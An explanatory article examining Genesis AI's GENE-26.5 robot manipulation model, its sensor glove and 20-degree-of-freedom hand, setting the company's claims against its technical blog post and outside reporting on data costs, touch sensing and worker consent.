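# GENE-26.5: Genesis AI's robot foundation model, sensor gloves and dexterous hand

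## Genesis AI and what it announced in May 2026

GENE-26.5 is a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data that its makers can adapt to control robots in many tasks. Genesis AI, a robotics startup based in Paris and San Carlos, California, announced it on 6 May 2026. The number in the name refers to the year and month. The model controls a pair of robot arms with human-like hands and is designed for manipulation, which in robotics means touching, holding and moving objects.

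The same day, the company also presented a robotic hand the size of a human one, a sensor glove that records what a person's hand does during ordinary work, a simulator for testing the model, and videos of a robot cooking, handling a pipette, solving a Rubik's cube and playing the piano. It described them in a press release, Genesis AI's *GENE 26.5* (2026), and in a longer technical blog post, Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026). According to the blog post, which is the more careful of the two, the model currently runs on a different hardware platform from the new hand, which is the next step on the company's roadmap. Anyone who read only the press release would assume that the new hand performed the tasks in the videos.

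### The company

Zhou Xian, the chief executive, and Théophile Gervet, the president, founded Genesis AI. Zhou had recently finished a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the European startup news site Sifted. Gervet had been a research scientist at Mistral AI, a French language model developer. Accounts of the founding date differ. *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (Dina, 2026) gives 2024. *Zhou Xian and Theophile Gervet*, on the website of Eclipse, one of the lead investors, gives 2025. A Reuters story, which Aaj TV ran as *French startup unveils AI model for robots and human-like hand*, gives early 2025. A start around December 2024 would explain the different dates. The simulator's developers released a first version before they founded the company, according to Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026).

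Genesis AI announced itself publicly on 1 July 2025 with $105 million of seed funding. Two American venture firms, Eclipse and Khosla Ventures, led the round. The other investors included the French public investment bank Bpifrance, former Google head Eric Schmidt, the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, and HSG, the fund formerly known as Sequoia China. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Raises $105 Million Seed From US, China VCs* (2025) pointed out that American and Chinese investors seldom back the same robotics company. Reuters noted that the sum equalled Mistral's record for a seed round. That comparison is slightly generous to Genesis AI, because Sifted understood that the money came in several tranches and included convertible bonds and debt as well as equity. Zhou told Business Insider that the team had about 60 people at the time of the GENE-26.5 launch, according to Outlook Business'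 *Can Robots Really Cook & Play Piano Like Humans?*.

In its funding announcement, Genesis AI (2025) promised a simulator that would generate synthetic training data at scale, alongside data from real robots. By the launch ten months later, the company had shifted to relying mainly on recordings of people, made with gloves and cameras, and was using the simulator to test its models.

### What "released" meant

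Genesis AI calls GENE-26.5 the "initial public release" in a family of models. A public release of an AI model usually lets outsiders download the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained network), run the code, or send requests to the developer's servers through a programming interface. Genesis AI offered none of these in either document; the public got videos and a blog post with some charts. The company did not put the hand or the glove on sale either, but it was looking for partner firms whose employees would wear the glove at work.

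In an interview for Fox News' *New AI brain lets robots move like humans*, Gervet said the company was showing individual components for now, and that small deployments with select partners could begin later in 2026. By November, Genesis had raised another $500 million, largely to build a wheeled robot called Eno. Marchandon and Sterling (2026) reported in *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation* that the company was then testing a small number of robots with customers and expected a wider rollout in 2027.

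The simulator is the exception, because Genesis AI publishes its source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. In 2025 the company said it would also open-source components of the foundation model, but it released none with the May 2026 announcement. Outside laboratories therefore cannot repeat any of the filmed tasks with GENE-26.5, and almost every technical figure about the model comes from Genesis AI, which sells it.

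### Why hands are harder than legs

In robotics, a policy is the trained program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. In a robot that cracks eggs, the policy takes in camera images and joint positions many times a second and outputs the next target for every joint. The number of targets depends on the robot's degrees of freedom, the independent ways its joints can move. A gripper that only opens and closes has one. The new Genesis hand has 20, so a policy for a pair of them must output 40 targets at each step, plus those for the arms.

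Contact is a deeper difficulty than the number of joints. A robot navigating a warehouse only has to move through free space without touching anything. A walking robot has to touch the ground, but the ground mostly stays put, one step resembles the next, and the robot can often recover from a stumble. In manipulation, Genesis AI argues, "Contact is the task." The robot must push and grip things whose weight, shape and friction it does not know in advance, and every touch changes the situation. If it grips an egg too loosely or too hard, it will drop or crush the egg and cannot try again with the same one. The contrast with walking is somewhat overstated, since ice and loose rubble are not stable ground, but the point about recovery is a good one.

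Errors also add up over a long task, so a robot that performs each step well can still fail often. The cooking video has more than 20 subtasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot completes each of 20 steps 95% of the time, that the steps fail independently, and that one failure ruins the dish. It would then finish the meal about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). At 99% per step, it would finish about 82% of the time. To finish nine meals in ten, it would need to complete each step roughly 99.5% of the time.

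### Why robots are short of training data

Robot developers have no equivalent of the internet text that chatbot developers can start from, because hardly anyone has recorded what hands do at work in a form that a robot could use. Genesis AI says that manipulation makes up over 80% of all physical labour and that almost none of it was ever recorded, but it gives no source for the 80% figure.

The established way to make such recordings is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. An operator might guide two robot arms through folding a towel while a computer stores the camera images and the commands. Each recorded attempt, successful or not, is called an episode. The recordings suit the robot well because it made the movements. But they are slow to collect, because each hour of data takes an hour of a trained operator's time and requires a robot and a workspace set up for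 recording rather than for the job.

Video is far cheaper. A worker can wear a head-mounted camera all day to record what is called egocentric video. But fingers hide one another from the camera, and a picture does not show how hard a hand is squeezing. Even a perfect recording would not remove the embodiment gap, the differences between human and robot bodies that make human movements hard to transfer. For example, a gripper with two flat jaws cannot copy the way a person rolls a pen between the thumb and two fingers.

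Genesis AI tries to close the gap through hardware, with a hand so like a human one that recordings carry over almost unchanged. Gervet overstated the need for this when he told Fox News that data about human hands will not translate well unless the robot's hand matches exactly. Benjie Holson, who proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of household challenges for robots, picked tasks that he thought would defeat machines with simple grippers and no sense of touch, such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" such machines. The robots he saw at Physical Intelligence, a rival company, had no force sensing and worked from vision. Delicate work therefore does not always require a human-like hand, though particular jobs may, and cracking an egg with one hand is a plausible candidate.

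Developers now usually train models in two stages, whatever the source of the data. They first pre-train the model on broad data, such as thousands of hours of people handling objects in kitchens and factories. They then fine-tune it on a small amount of data for one task, such as half an hour of a robot using a pipette. If a model can do a task without any training on that task, this is called zero-shot performance. An example is a robot that whisks eggs on request without having been trained to whisk.

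Genesis AI is aiming for "instant deployment", in which a robot starts useful work in a new place straight away, with almost no fine-tuning. For most of the challenging skills in its videos, the model still needed fine-tuning on up to an hour of robot data for the task, which the company says is fewer than 200 episodes for skills that last under 20 seconds. An hour is not much, and if the figure holds up, it is one of the more interesting in the announcement. The zero-shot results that the company describes come from simulation.

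### The demonstrations

Genesis AI labels all the videos as autonomous and shown at real speed. It also says that a single model with one set of weights performed everything except the piano pieces.

| Demonstration | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Cooking | Works through a four-minute recipe with more than 20 subtasks, including one-handed egg cracking and cutting a tomato with both hands |
| Smoothie | Prepares a drink from raw ingredients and serves it; in a second clip, handles a wrapped straw and flips it round within one hand |
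| Laboratory pipetting | Moves liquid from a beaker to a tube, screws on a 1 cm cap and loads the tube into a centrifuge |
| Rubik's cube | Solves the cube in mid-air with two hands, while separate software works out the moves |
| Multi-object grasping | Picks up four objects of different sizes in one hand and sorts them into bins |
| Wire harnessing | Bundles cables, hangs them on stands and wraps them in tape |
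| Piano | Plays *Ferris Wheel* and a clip of *Rush E*, using a separately trained policy |

The piano exception appears only in the blog post. In the press release, the company lists the piano among the things GENE-26.5 can do.

The company chose these tasks using five axes of difficulty, which it defines roughly as follows. The examples come from the videos, but their pairing with the axes here is only illustrative.

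- Spatial precision is how accurately the robot must place a contact, an object or a tool. Fitting a pipette into its plastic tip leaves a margin of millimetres.
- Temporal composition is when, and how fast, the movements have to happen. A fast piano piece is the extreme case.
- Contact richness is the number and variety of simultaneous contacts, as when one hand holds four objects in four different grips.
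- Contact coordination is how tightly those contacts must work in step. Several fingers have to move together to flip a straw without dropping or crushing it.
- Tool-mediated interaction is the use of objects to extend the robot's reach, whether as designed or in some improvised way. While moving diced tomato, the robot braces the knife against the cutting board.

Richness and coordination are easy to confuse. A fist around a hammer handle makes many contacts that need little synchronising, whereas handling the straw takes only a few fingertips but a lot of timing. The axes are useful for describing why one task is harder than another, but they are not a measuring scale, because Genesis AI gives them no units and doesn't say where human ability lies on any of them.

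### "Human-level" and "near-human level"

That omission matters because Genesis AI's press release claims "human-level" manipulation for its model, which the company says is a first for any robot. Zhou adds that the robots do what only human hands could, "reliably, at scale". The blog post makes a weaker claim. Its title refers to advancing manipulation "to Human Level", but the heading over the results reads "near-human level", and the conclusion describes the model as "an early but important step" in that direction. Trade journalists used the phrase "human-level" with some care. *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026), in The Robot Report, puts it in quotation marks and attributes the claim to the company.

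A claim of human-level performance needs a comparison with a human. *Where autonomy works*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a reasonable checklist for judging autonomous robots: how often the robot succeeds, how it fails, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs to run, under what constraints it works, and how far the skill transfers. Genesis AI has something to report on transfer, since it tested fine-tuning on tasks it had kept out of pre-training. For the filmed tasks, neither text gives a success rate, the number of attempts, a human's time on the same job or a running cost. The footage runs at real speed, so editing did not make a slow robot look quick. One good take per task can support "near-human" as a description of how the movements look, but not Zhou's "reliably", which also depends on takes that nobody outside the company has seen.

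## The sensor gloves and the human data behind the model

Genesis AI wants to make up for the shortage of training data with a glove that people wear while doing their ordinary jobs. A lab technician or a line cook makes thousands of skilled hand movements in a shift, and the company hopes to record them without slowing anyone down. In a June 2026 talk, a speaker for Genesis AI said that other recording equipment gets in the way. Some systems have the operator steer a robot by moving a plastic exoskeleton, but the operator cannot feel what the robot touches. Others require people to wear copies of the robot's gripper, which prevent an experienced mechanic or cook from doing the job. Genesis AI chose to build a robot hand shaped like a person's so that people could work with their own hands while being recorded.

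### What the glove records

The glove locates the wearer's fingers with an electromagnetic field. Genesis AI describes this only as "EMF-based finger tracking", but the general technique is well known. A small coil, usually on the wrist or the back of the hand, produces a weak magnetic field, and sensors on the fingers measure it. The field's strength and direction at each sensor depend on the sensor's position and orientation, so a computer can calculate the finger's position from the measurements. Skin and bone hardly disturb the field, so a finger hidden behind a jar is as easy to locate as one in plain view, which is a big advantage over video.

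The precision can be good at short range. The field of a small coil weakens with the cube of the distance ($B \propto 1/r^3$), so a percentage error in the measured strength causes a percentage error in distance only a third as large. If a fingertip is 10 cm from the coil and the measurement is 3% off, the computer will misplace the fingertip by about 1 mm. Metal is the usual problem with this technique because it distorts the field, and Genesis AI wants to record in factories and kitchens, where people handle steel tools and frying pans. The company gives no accuracy figures for the glove in either of its launch documents.

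The glove also has what the company calls "tactile-sensing electronic skin". An electronic skin is a thin, flexible sheet of small sensors, most commonly pressure sensors. Genesis AI says the sensing is dense and covers the hand, but does not say how many sensors there are, how often they are read, or whether they can detect a sideways pull on the skin. Detecting that pull would be valuable because an object about to slip drags on the fingertips before it moves.

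Finger positions and pressures don't show what the hand is holding, so the system also needs a camera. Genesis AI lists vision among the signals in its glove data but doesn't say where the camera is. Dina, citing TechCrunch, reported that by November 2026 workers were wearing headset cameras along with the gloves.

### From a worker's hand to a training example

Suppose that a technician wearing the glove screws a cap onto a sample tube. Genesis AI has not published its processing steps in detail, but from the signals it lists, the recording would probably become training data roughly like this:

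1. The finger trackers measure how the thumb and index finger roll the cap round. The electronic skin registers the pressure rising as the thread tightens, and the camera films the tube.
2. Software lines up these streams by time, so that every video frame has matching finger positions and pressures.
3. A person or another AI model adds a description, such as "screw the cap onto the tube". Genesis AI includes language in its glove data but doesn't say who or what writes it.
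4. Software converts the technician's finger positions into positions for the robot's fingers. Engineers call this retargeting, and Genesis AI aims to make it almost trivial by matching the robot's hand to the human one.
5. The training software takes short stretches of the recording and has the model predict the movement that follows, given the pictures, the description, the current hand position and the touch signals.

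The last step is simplified, since GENE-26.5 can also train on recordings in which some of these signals are missing.

The glove alone does not provide everything the robot needs. Finger trackers show how the fingers sit relative to the hand, but the robot also needs data on where the hand was relative to the tube. A headset camera or a separate wrist tracker could supply that, but Genesis AI does not describe its method. The recording also contains no motor commands, because a human hand has no motors. The robot can learn from it only if its control software makes the robot's fingers follow the predicted movement closely.

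### The 1:1:1 match

Genesis AI calls the match between the glove, the wearer's hand and the robot's hand "1:1:1 mapping". In Money Today's *Eric Schmidt and Vinod Khosla Fall for Robot Company* (2026), a Korean interview available in machine translation, Gervet said this puts all three in the same coordinate system. If the glove measures a 40-degree bend in the middle joint of the index finger, the robot bends the same joint by 40 degrees.

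The sizes have to match as well as the joints. Imagine a robot hand that is a perfect copy of the technician's but a tenth larger in every dimension. When the technician pinches a cap 10 mm wide, the larger hand would bend its joints by the same angles and end up with a gap of 11 mm between its fingertips. It would never touch the cap. Software can correct for this, but each correction is a guess about which parts of the movement mattered. (People's hands also differ by more than a tenth, so even an exact copy of one hand would need some correction for most wearers.)

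The match extends to touch. Genesis AI says that the person's hand and the robot's can share the glove's interface, which keeps the data consistent between recording and use. If both have the same electronic skin, a firm pinch should produce similar signals on each. With different sensors, the model would have to learn that two different signal patterns represent the same touch.

In its press release, Genesis AI presents all this as already achieved and says it has "closed the embodiment gap". But GENE-26.5 was not running on the company's new hand at launch, so the filmed tasks cannot show how well the 1:1:1 match works. The company calls the hand in the videos highly dexterous but less like a human hand than the new one, and doesn't say whether it could sense touch. Its list of the signals in each type of training data includes touch for the glove but only controls for the robot.

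Sunday, a rival startup, designs its glove to match its robot's hand, the reverse of Genesis's approach. According to Sacra's *Sunday Trains Memo Without Teleoperation*, a short investor-research note, the glove copies the three-fingered gripper of Sunday's home robot, Memo, and the company says it converts human motions into robot movements with about 90% fidelity. The note doesn't define fidelity. A person wearing the glove has to work as if they had three fingers, which is good enough for clearing a table but would be awkward in a laboratory. The design does let Sunday use a simpler and probably sturdier robot hand.

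### Three sources of human data

Gloves supply only part of the data. Genesis AI combines them with egocentric video and with third-person video from the internet.

| Source | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves | Precise finger movements and touch | Scale, since every wearer needs the equipment |
| Egocentric video | Natural work in many real places | Touch, and any finger that the camera cannot see |
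| Internet video | A huge range of activities and objects | Touch, a consistent viewpoint, and often a clear view of the hands |

The company says these sources together "span the quality–quantity Pareto frontier". A Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option beats on every count. An hour of glove data contains more information about the hand than an hour of internet video, but far more video is available, so neither replaces the other. For example, internet video might show five hundred kinds of kitchen, while glove recordings from two kitchens show how hard to grip a whisk.

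Genesis AI also uses a small amount of robot data, including the task-specific recordings it used to fine-tune the model for most of its harder demonstrations. In the Korean interview, Gervet appeared to say that the company trains only on real-world human data, which, taken literally, contradicts the company's blog post. He was explaining why Genesis AI keeps simulated data out of training, and the machine translation may have lost a qualification.

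### What is in the 200,000 hours

Genesis AI says that it and its partners have collected more than 200,000 hours of data "across these modalities". It doesn't say how much came from gloves, worn cameras or other sources, and the phrase doesn't make clear whether the total includes internet video. The mix matters because 200,000 hours of precise finger movements and touch would be much more remarkable than the same amount of mostly video.

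A rough calculation suggests that gloves account for a small part of the 200,000 hours. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, so the total corresponds to 100 people recording full time for a year. According to Dina, citing TechCrunch, more than 100 workers around the world were wearing the gloves in November 2026, six months after the company announced the total. In May, it was still "engaging with partners" to get the glove into workplaces. Genesis AI may have had many earlier wearers whom it didn't mention, but more likely, most of the hours came from cameras.

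The company wants to collect far more data. The speaker at the June talk said that the glove would let it scale to "tens of millions of hours". Even ten million hours would take 100 full-time wearers 50 years, or 5,000 of them one year. Genesis AI seems to have had something on that scale in mind. Particle.news' *Genesis AI Unveils Eno, Wheeled General‑Purpose Robot* (2026), an aggregator's summary, mentions a wireless version of the glove in development and a plan to make thousands of gloves later in 2026. A hundred or so wearers in November is far fewer than thousands, although factories can make gloves faster than a startup can negotiate access to workplaces. Zhou told Reuters that some of the $500 million raised that month would fund more data collection.

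### How cheap the glove is

In its press release, Genesis AI says the glove is "100 times cheaper than typical options in terms of hardware cost", but doesn't identify those options. Gervet gave Money Today the same ratio, comparing the glove with "existing equipment". In June, Popa (2026) reported in *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race* that the gloves cost about $300 a pair, about 100 times less than teleoperation setups.

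At $300, a factor of 100 implies that the alternative costs $30,000. That is plausible for teleoperation, since it requires a robot. Sensei, a startup that sells its own recording devices, says in a pitch on Y Combinator's website that a working teleoperation platform often costs more than $40,000. Sensei has an interest in making teleoperation look expensive, but two robot arms with hands could easily cost that much.

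The price advantage disappears when the glove is compared with other wearable devices. Sensei prices its platform at under $300, and Sunday's kit costs $400, including a camera, according to Sacra. The claim of a hundredfold saving is therefore reasonable if it compares recording people with recording robots, but misleading if "typical options" means other companies' gloves. Genesis AI's glove may still be better value, since $300 would be an impressive price for a pair with finger tracking and touch sensing across the whole hand, but the company would have to publish its specifications to show that.

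Hardware is also a small part of what data costs. If a $40,000 robot lasts for 5,000 hours of recording and a $300 pair of gloves lasts for 1,000 hours, the robot adds $8 to the cost of each hour and the gloves add 30 cents. With an operator or wearer who costs $25 an hour, the totals are $33.00 and $25.30, so an hour of glove data is only about a quarter cheaper. The lifetimes and hourly wage are invented, but if the developer pays for the wearer's time, no sensible choice of them would make glove data 100 times cheaper.

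The saving is much larger if the developer does not pay for that time. An employer already pays a technician who wears the glove during a normal shift, so Genesis AI might pay for little more than the equipment and the processing. The economic case for the glove rests on this saving, which depends more on agreements with employers and workers than on electronics.

Popa also mentions a reported teleoperation cost of up to $6,000 an hour. At that rate, seven hours of recording would cost more than a $40,000 robot. The figure may be accurate for some unusually elaborate project, but it is a poor baseline for judging the glove.

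### The claim of five times greater efficiency

Genesis AI says that in internal testing the glove achieved "up to five times greater data collection efficiency with better quality" than traditional teleoperation. Popa describes the gain as up to five times more usable data per session. The company has not said which tasks it tested, how many people took part, how experienced the teleoperators were, or how it judged quality. The fivefold figure is a maximum, so the average gain could be much lower.

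The figure is still believable, because people work much faster with their own hands than through a robot. If someone can crack an egg in six seconds by hand but needs 30 seconds by teleoperation, the glove will record five times as many eggs in an hour. The gain is probably larger for delicate tasks than for simple ones such as moving a box.

A developer needs to know how much the robot learns from each recording. A teleoperated episode shows the robot doing the task with its own cameras and motors, while a glove episode shows a person doing it. If the model learned only a fifth as much from a glove episode, the gain in speed would be worth nothing. A fair test would train the same model on two datasets, one recorded with gloves and the other by teleoperation on the same budget, and compare how often the robots succeed. Genesis AI has not published such a test.

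### Brooks's objection

The touch sensors are important to the company's case because of a well-known argument that robots cannot learn dexterity from video. Rodney Brooks made this argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. Brooks built humanoid robots at MIT for years and founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of factory robots. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he also has a commercial interest in the subject.

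Many roboticists have concluded that enough data about hands will produce dexterity, just as training networks on huge amounts of data produced speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks replies that in each of those cases engineers first converted the raw data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands. Engineers knew how to do this because telephone companies had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, and there is no established way to record a touch, store it, send it and play it back.

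Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. He points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after the researchers have anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. Brooks also cites an estimate that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to stretching or the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

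He concludes that companies collecting only video are collecting the wrong data, and he names Figure and Tesla, two developers of humanoid robots. According to a press report he quotes, Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing tasks such as folding a T-shirt.

Genesis AI has a partial answer, since its glove records touch. Brooks welcomes work in this direction and describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand rigidly attached, about 10 cm from their own. The person's fingers drive the robot's fingers, which have touch sensors, and the person feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks calls this "a step beyond simply collecting visual data", though still a long way from capturing everything a person feels. The MIT device records touch from the robot's own skin, so the data needs no translation from a human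 hand. Genesis AI's glove lacks this advantage, but it lets people handle objects directly, which is much more practical on a production line.

How far the glove meets the objection depends on what its electronic skin can detect. If the skin measures only pressure, it will miss much of the slipping and stretching that Brooks describes. The glove also cannot record the tension in the wearer's muscles, which people use to judge weight and force. Any sensor layer between the fingertip and the object could dull the wearer's sense of touch. The match experiment is an extreme case, but it suggests that a clumsy glove would record slower and less skilful work than the same person does without it. Genesis AI describes the glove as "minimally-invasive" but gives no measurements of how fast people work with and without it.

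Most of the 200,000 hours probably contain no touch data, if the estimate above is right. Genesis AI designed its model to infer missing signals from the ones it has. In principle, the model could learn from the glove recordings what a firm grip looks like and then estimate the pressure in an ordinary video. That might work for a sponge, which visibly changes shape when squeezed, but it would be much harder for a glass jar, which looks the same whether someone holds it gently or tightly.

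There is also evidence that Brooks puts too much weight on touch. His essay relies on criticisms by Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI, who listed the lack of force feedback and touch among the main limits on robot learning. But Holson later admitted that he had underestimated robots without those senses. The woman with numb fingertips also eventually lit the match. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingers and could still feel forces through the rest of her hand, so her success doesn't show that someone could learn the skill without touch.

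Training GENE-26.5 with and without the touch signals and comparing how many eggs each version breaks would directly test whether touch data helps. Genesis AI reports that more pre-training data improves the model, but it doesn't separate the contribution of touch from that of finger tracking or plain video. Touch data could plausibly help, especially with slippery or fragile objects and anything the hand hides from the camera, but the company has not yet published evidence that it does.

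### Recording people at work

The glove would be most useful on people with skills that are hard to put into words. Genesis AI mentions the intuition of an assembly worker, the precision of a lab technician and the speed of a kitchen line, and calls such knowledge "the world's most valuable physical expertise". It plans to gather this into "the world's largest human skill library". In its launch documents, the company does not name the partner firms or say whether the people wearing the glove get extra pay, can refuse, or can have their recordings deleted later.

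Those terms matter more than usual because the employer is involved. A worker whose manager hands out the gloves may find it awkward to refuse, even if the form says participation is voluntary. The recordings could also help train a robot for the same job. Gervet told Money Today that he wants robots to benefit companies, workers and society, and to give people time for more meaningful and creative work. This long-term aim leaves open what a worker gets now for a year of recordings.

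Employers also have reasons to hesitate. Finger positions and pressures alone would reveal little about a factory, but a headset camera records machines, screens, unreleased products and colleagues who may not have agreed to be filmed. A pharmaceutical laboratory might accept the glove and refuse the camera, and without pictures the glove data would be much less useful for training. The privacy policy on the company's product page, Genesis AI's *Eno* (2026), explains what the company does with information from its contact form, but recording someone's hands for a whole shift calls for very different terms.

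Other companies are already recording workers on a large scale. IBTimes UK's *Indian Factory Workers Wear GoPros to Train AI Robots* (2026) describes people in India filming factory and household tasks, amid growing concern about consent, exploitation and workers losing their jobs to the robots they help to train. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, has launched a platform on which gig workers make such videos. The startup says its customers include three frontier AI labs. Neither report concerns Genesis AI, but both show the kind of labour market where it is looking for data. Gig workers at least take on the recording as a job, whereas someone who wears a glove on an ordinary shift produces the data as a by-product of a job they already have.

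Paying people to wear the gloves would make the data much more expensive, but perhaps still affordable. Five thousand pairs of gloves at $300 a pair would cost $1.5 million. If 5,000 people wore them full time for a year, they would record ten million hours of data. Paying each person an extra $5 an hour would cost Genesis AI another $50 million, a tenth of what it raised in November.

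## The 20-degree-of-freedom hand

Genesis AI designed Genesis Hand 1.0 to reproduce the glove recordings. It is the size of a human hand and has 20 active degrees of freedom, with soft material over the palm and fingers. According to Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control*, a news story from the day after the launch, all 20 motors are inside the hand.

"Active" means that a motor drives the movement. Hand makers count degrees of freedom differently. The Chinese company X2Robot, for example, advertises a hand with 20 degrees of freedom but only 15 actuators, so some of its joints cannot move independently. In principle, software can command all 20 movements of the Genesis hand separately.

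Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026), a survey of the robot hands at a Shanghai AI conference in July, puts an adult human hand at around 20 to 22 functional degrees of freedom, so Genesis AI's 20 is close. Genesis AI doesn't say how it distributes them, although four for each finger and four for the thumb would be the obvious layout. In its press release, the company describes hardware that "exactly matches the human hand". That is probably too strong, because a human palm folds when the thumb reaches across to the little finger, and a robot hand with that layout and a rigid palm could not copy the fold.

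The soft covering protects the hand and improves its grip. A smooth object can pivot around a hard fingertip because they touch at close to a single point, while a soft fingertip flattens into a patch that resists twisting. A soft fingertip also tolerates small positioning errors, because a pad that compresses by 2 mm may still hold an object when the finger stops 1 mm short. Soft skins wear out, and Genesis AI doesn't say what the material is or how long it should last.

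### Direct drive, tendons and linkages

Genesis AI calls the hand direct-drive. Strictly, this means that the motor turns the joint without gears. Hand makers often use the term more loosely for a hand in which each joint has its own motor close by, with no cables or rods between them. In ROBOTIS's *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2*, for example, an engineer contrasts direct drive with "tendons or linkages" rather than with gears. Gears greatly affect how a hand behaves, but Genesis AI doesn't say whether its motors have them.

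Gears reduce heat. A motor's torque (turning force) is proportional to the current through it, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. If a motor with resistance $R$ and torque constant $k$ drives a joint through gears of ratio $N$, the heat it produces while holding a joint torque $\tau$ is

$$P = I^2R = \frac{R\,\tau^2}{N^2k^2}$$

Gripping twice as hard therefore produces four times the heat. A 10:1 gear cuts the heat to a hundredth, ignoring friction. Without gears, a small motor inside a finger can pinch hard for a moment but may overheat if it has to hold on, so a continuous force rating is more informative than a peak one. Honda's *MULTI-FINGERED HAND* page lists a continuous fingertip force of 50 N, about the weight of a 5 kg object, and a hold duration of 150 seconds.

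But gears also make a finger harder to push from outside. With the same 10:1 gear, the motor's spinning part resists a push on the finger as if it were 100 times heavier, and the gear teeth add friction. Roboticists call a joint back-drivable if it yields to such a push. A back-drivable finger gives way when it hits a table, and its motor current is a fairly good guide to how hard it is pressing.

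Genesis AI calls all 20 of its joints back-drivable but gives no torque figure. Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026) reports a back-drivable torque of 0.05 N·m for a new direct-drive hand from Inspire Robots, a Chinese hand maker. This is presumably the torque needed to move a joint from outside. With the fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle, it corresponds to a push of about 0.6 N, roughly the weight of an egg. Lighter contacts would be hard to detect from the motor current alone, so the fingertips need their own sensors, which Inspire's hand has.

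In a tendon-driven hand, motors outside the hand, often in the forearm, pull the fingers with cables. Human fingers work in much the same way, with their strongest closing muscles in the forearm. The humanoid developer 1X copied that arrangement for its Neo robot, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. The hand can be light and strong because the motors don't have to fit inside it. Gasgoo lists the cable-driven Pantheon Hand 20, which weighs 290 grams and grips with 500 N, but its motors are housed separately and presumably add weight further up the arm. The drawback is that the cables stretch, rub and eventually fray. Friction along their path also masks light touches, and bending the wrist can change the tension in every finger.

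Linkages are rigid rods that carry motion from a motor to a joint. They are strong and don't stretch, but designers often use one rod to move two joints together. The finger then curls in a fixed pattern, which works well for holding a box but badly for flipping a straw.

Direct drive suits Genesis AI's plan because the company wants the robot to copy recorded joint angles, and a tendon that stretches would add error to each copy. But the arm has to carry 20 motors at its far end, where extra weight is hardest to move quickly. The Linker Hand O30, another direct-drive hand with 20 degrees of freedom, weighs 740 grams, according to Gasgoo. A human hand weighs roughly 400 grams. Genesis AI has not published the weight of its own hand.

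### What happens when a robot copies a pinch

The match with the human hand matters most at the fingertips. Suppose that a technician pinches a small cap between the thumb and index finger. The three segments of the index finger measure 45, 25 and 20 mm, and each joint bends by 30°. The fingertip is then

$$x = 45\cos 30^\circ + 25\cos 60^\circ + 20\cos 90^\circ \approx 51 \text{ mm}$$

in front of the knuckle and, by the same sum with sines, 64 mm below it. At that point it presses the cap against the thumb.

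If a robot with the same thumb but a 10% longer index finger copies the three angles, its fingertip heads for a point 8 mm beyond the contact, so it will knock the cap away or squeeze it far too hard. A robot finger of the right length but with a rigid end joint does worse, because bending its two working joints by 30° leaves the fingertip 10 mm from the cap.

Retargeting software tries to correct such errors. A common method is to search for the joint angles $q$ that bring the robot's fingertip $f(q)$ as close as possible to the recorded position $p$:

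$$\min_q \lVert f(q) - p \rVert^2$$

For the finger with the rigid end joint, the search finds that bending the knuckle 27° and the middle joint 48° puts the fingertip exactly in the right place on the cap. But the fingertip points about 15° away from the direction of the technician's fingertip, so a different part of the pad touches the cap. This hardly matters for lifting the cap, but it could matter a lot for rolling it between two fingers to screw it on. Because this finger bends at only two joints, the software can match either the fingertip's position or its angle, but not both.

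A robot hand with the same segment lengths and joints as the technician's can copy the technician's joint angles directly. Genesis AI says this effectively removes the need for complex retargeting and results in "near-lossless information transfer". Matching the geometry should reduce retargeting and the information lost in it, but even a perfect copy of the hand misses its target if the angles are slightly wrong. In this example, a 2° error at the knuckle, from the glove or the motor, moves the fingertip by about 3 mm.

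Force is harder to transfer than position. If the cap and the two soft fingertips have a combined stiffness of 1 N per millimetre, a 1 mm position error changes the grip force by 1 N, enough to drop a light object or damage a delicate one. Copying the movement alone therefore does not reproduce the grip force, and the policy has to correct it using the robot's sensor readings.

Genesis AI could measure the loss by having several people with different hands wear the glove, replaying their movements on Hand 1.0 without correction, and reporting the errors in fingertip position and contact force. Running the same recordings on a less human-like hand with good retargeting software would provide a useful comparison. The company has published no such results, so "near-lossless" remains a design goal.

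### Whose hands are in the May videos?

Genesis AI's spokespeople described the filmed hands as the company's own. In TechRadar's *A robot hand wiping some egg off its fingers with a towel*, Vivian Sun, the company's vice president of commercial and strategy, said, "These hands are made proprietary to Genesis AI". In an interview that the radio station KLIN republished, Gervet said that "our robotic hands" could make an omelette from start to finish and that the company built them to match human hands exactly.

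The press release gives the same impression, but according to the company's technical blog post, the model ran on other hardware. The blog post is better evidence because the company's engineers had no obvious reason to understate their own hardware, while "our hands" in an interview could mean any hands the company uses. The engineers also write that the tasks used the same hardware platform, so this should hold for all the task videos. A separate clip shows Hand 1.0 moving and compares it with a human hand.

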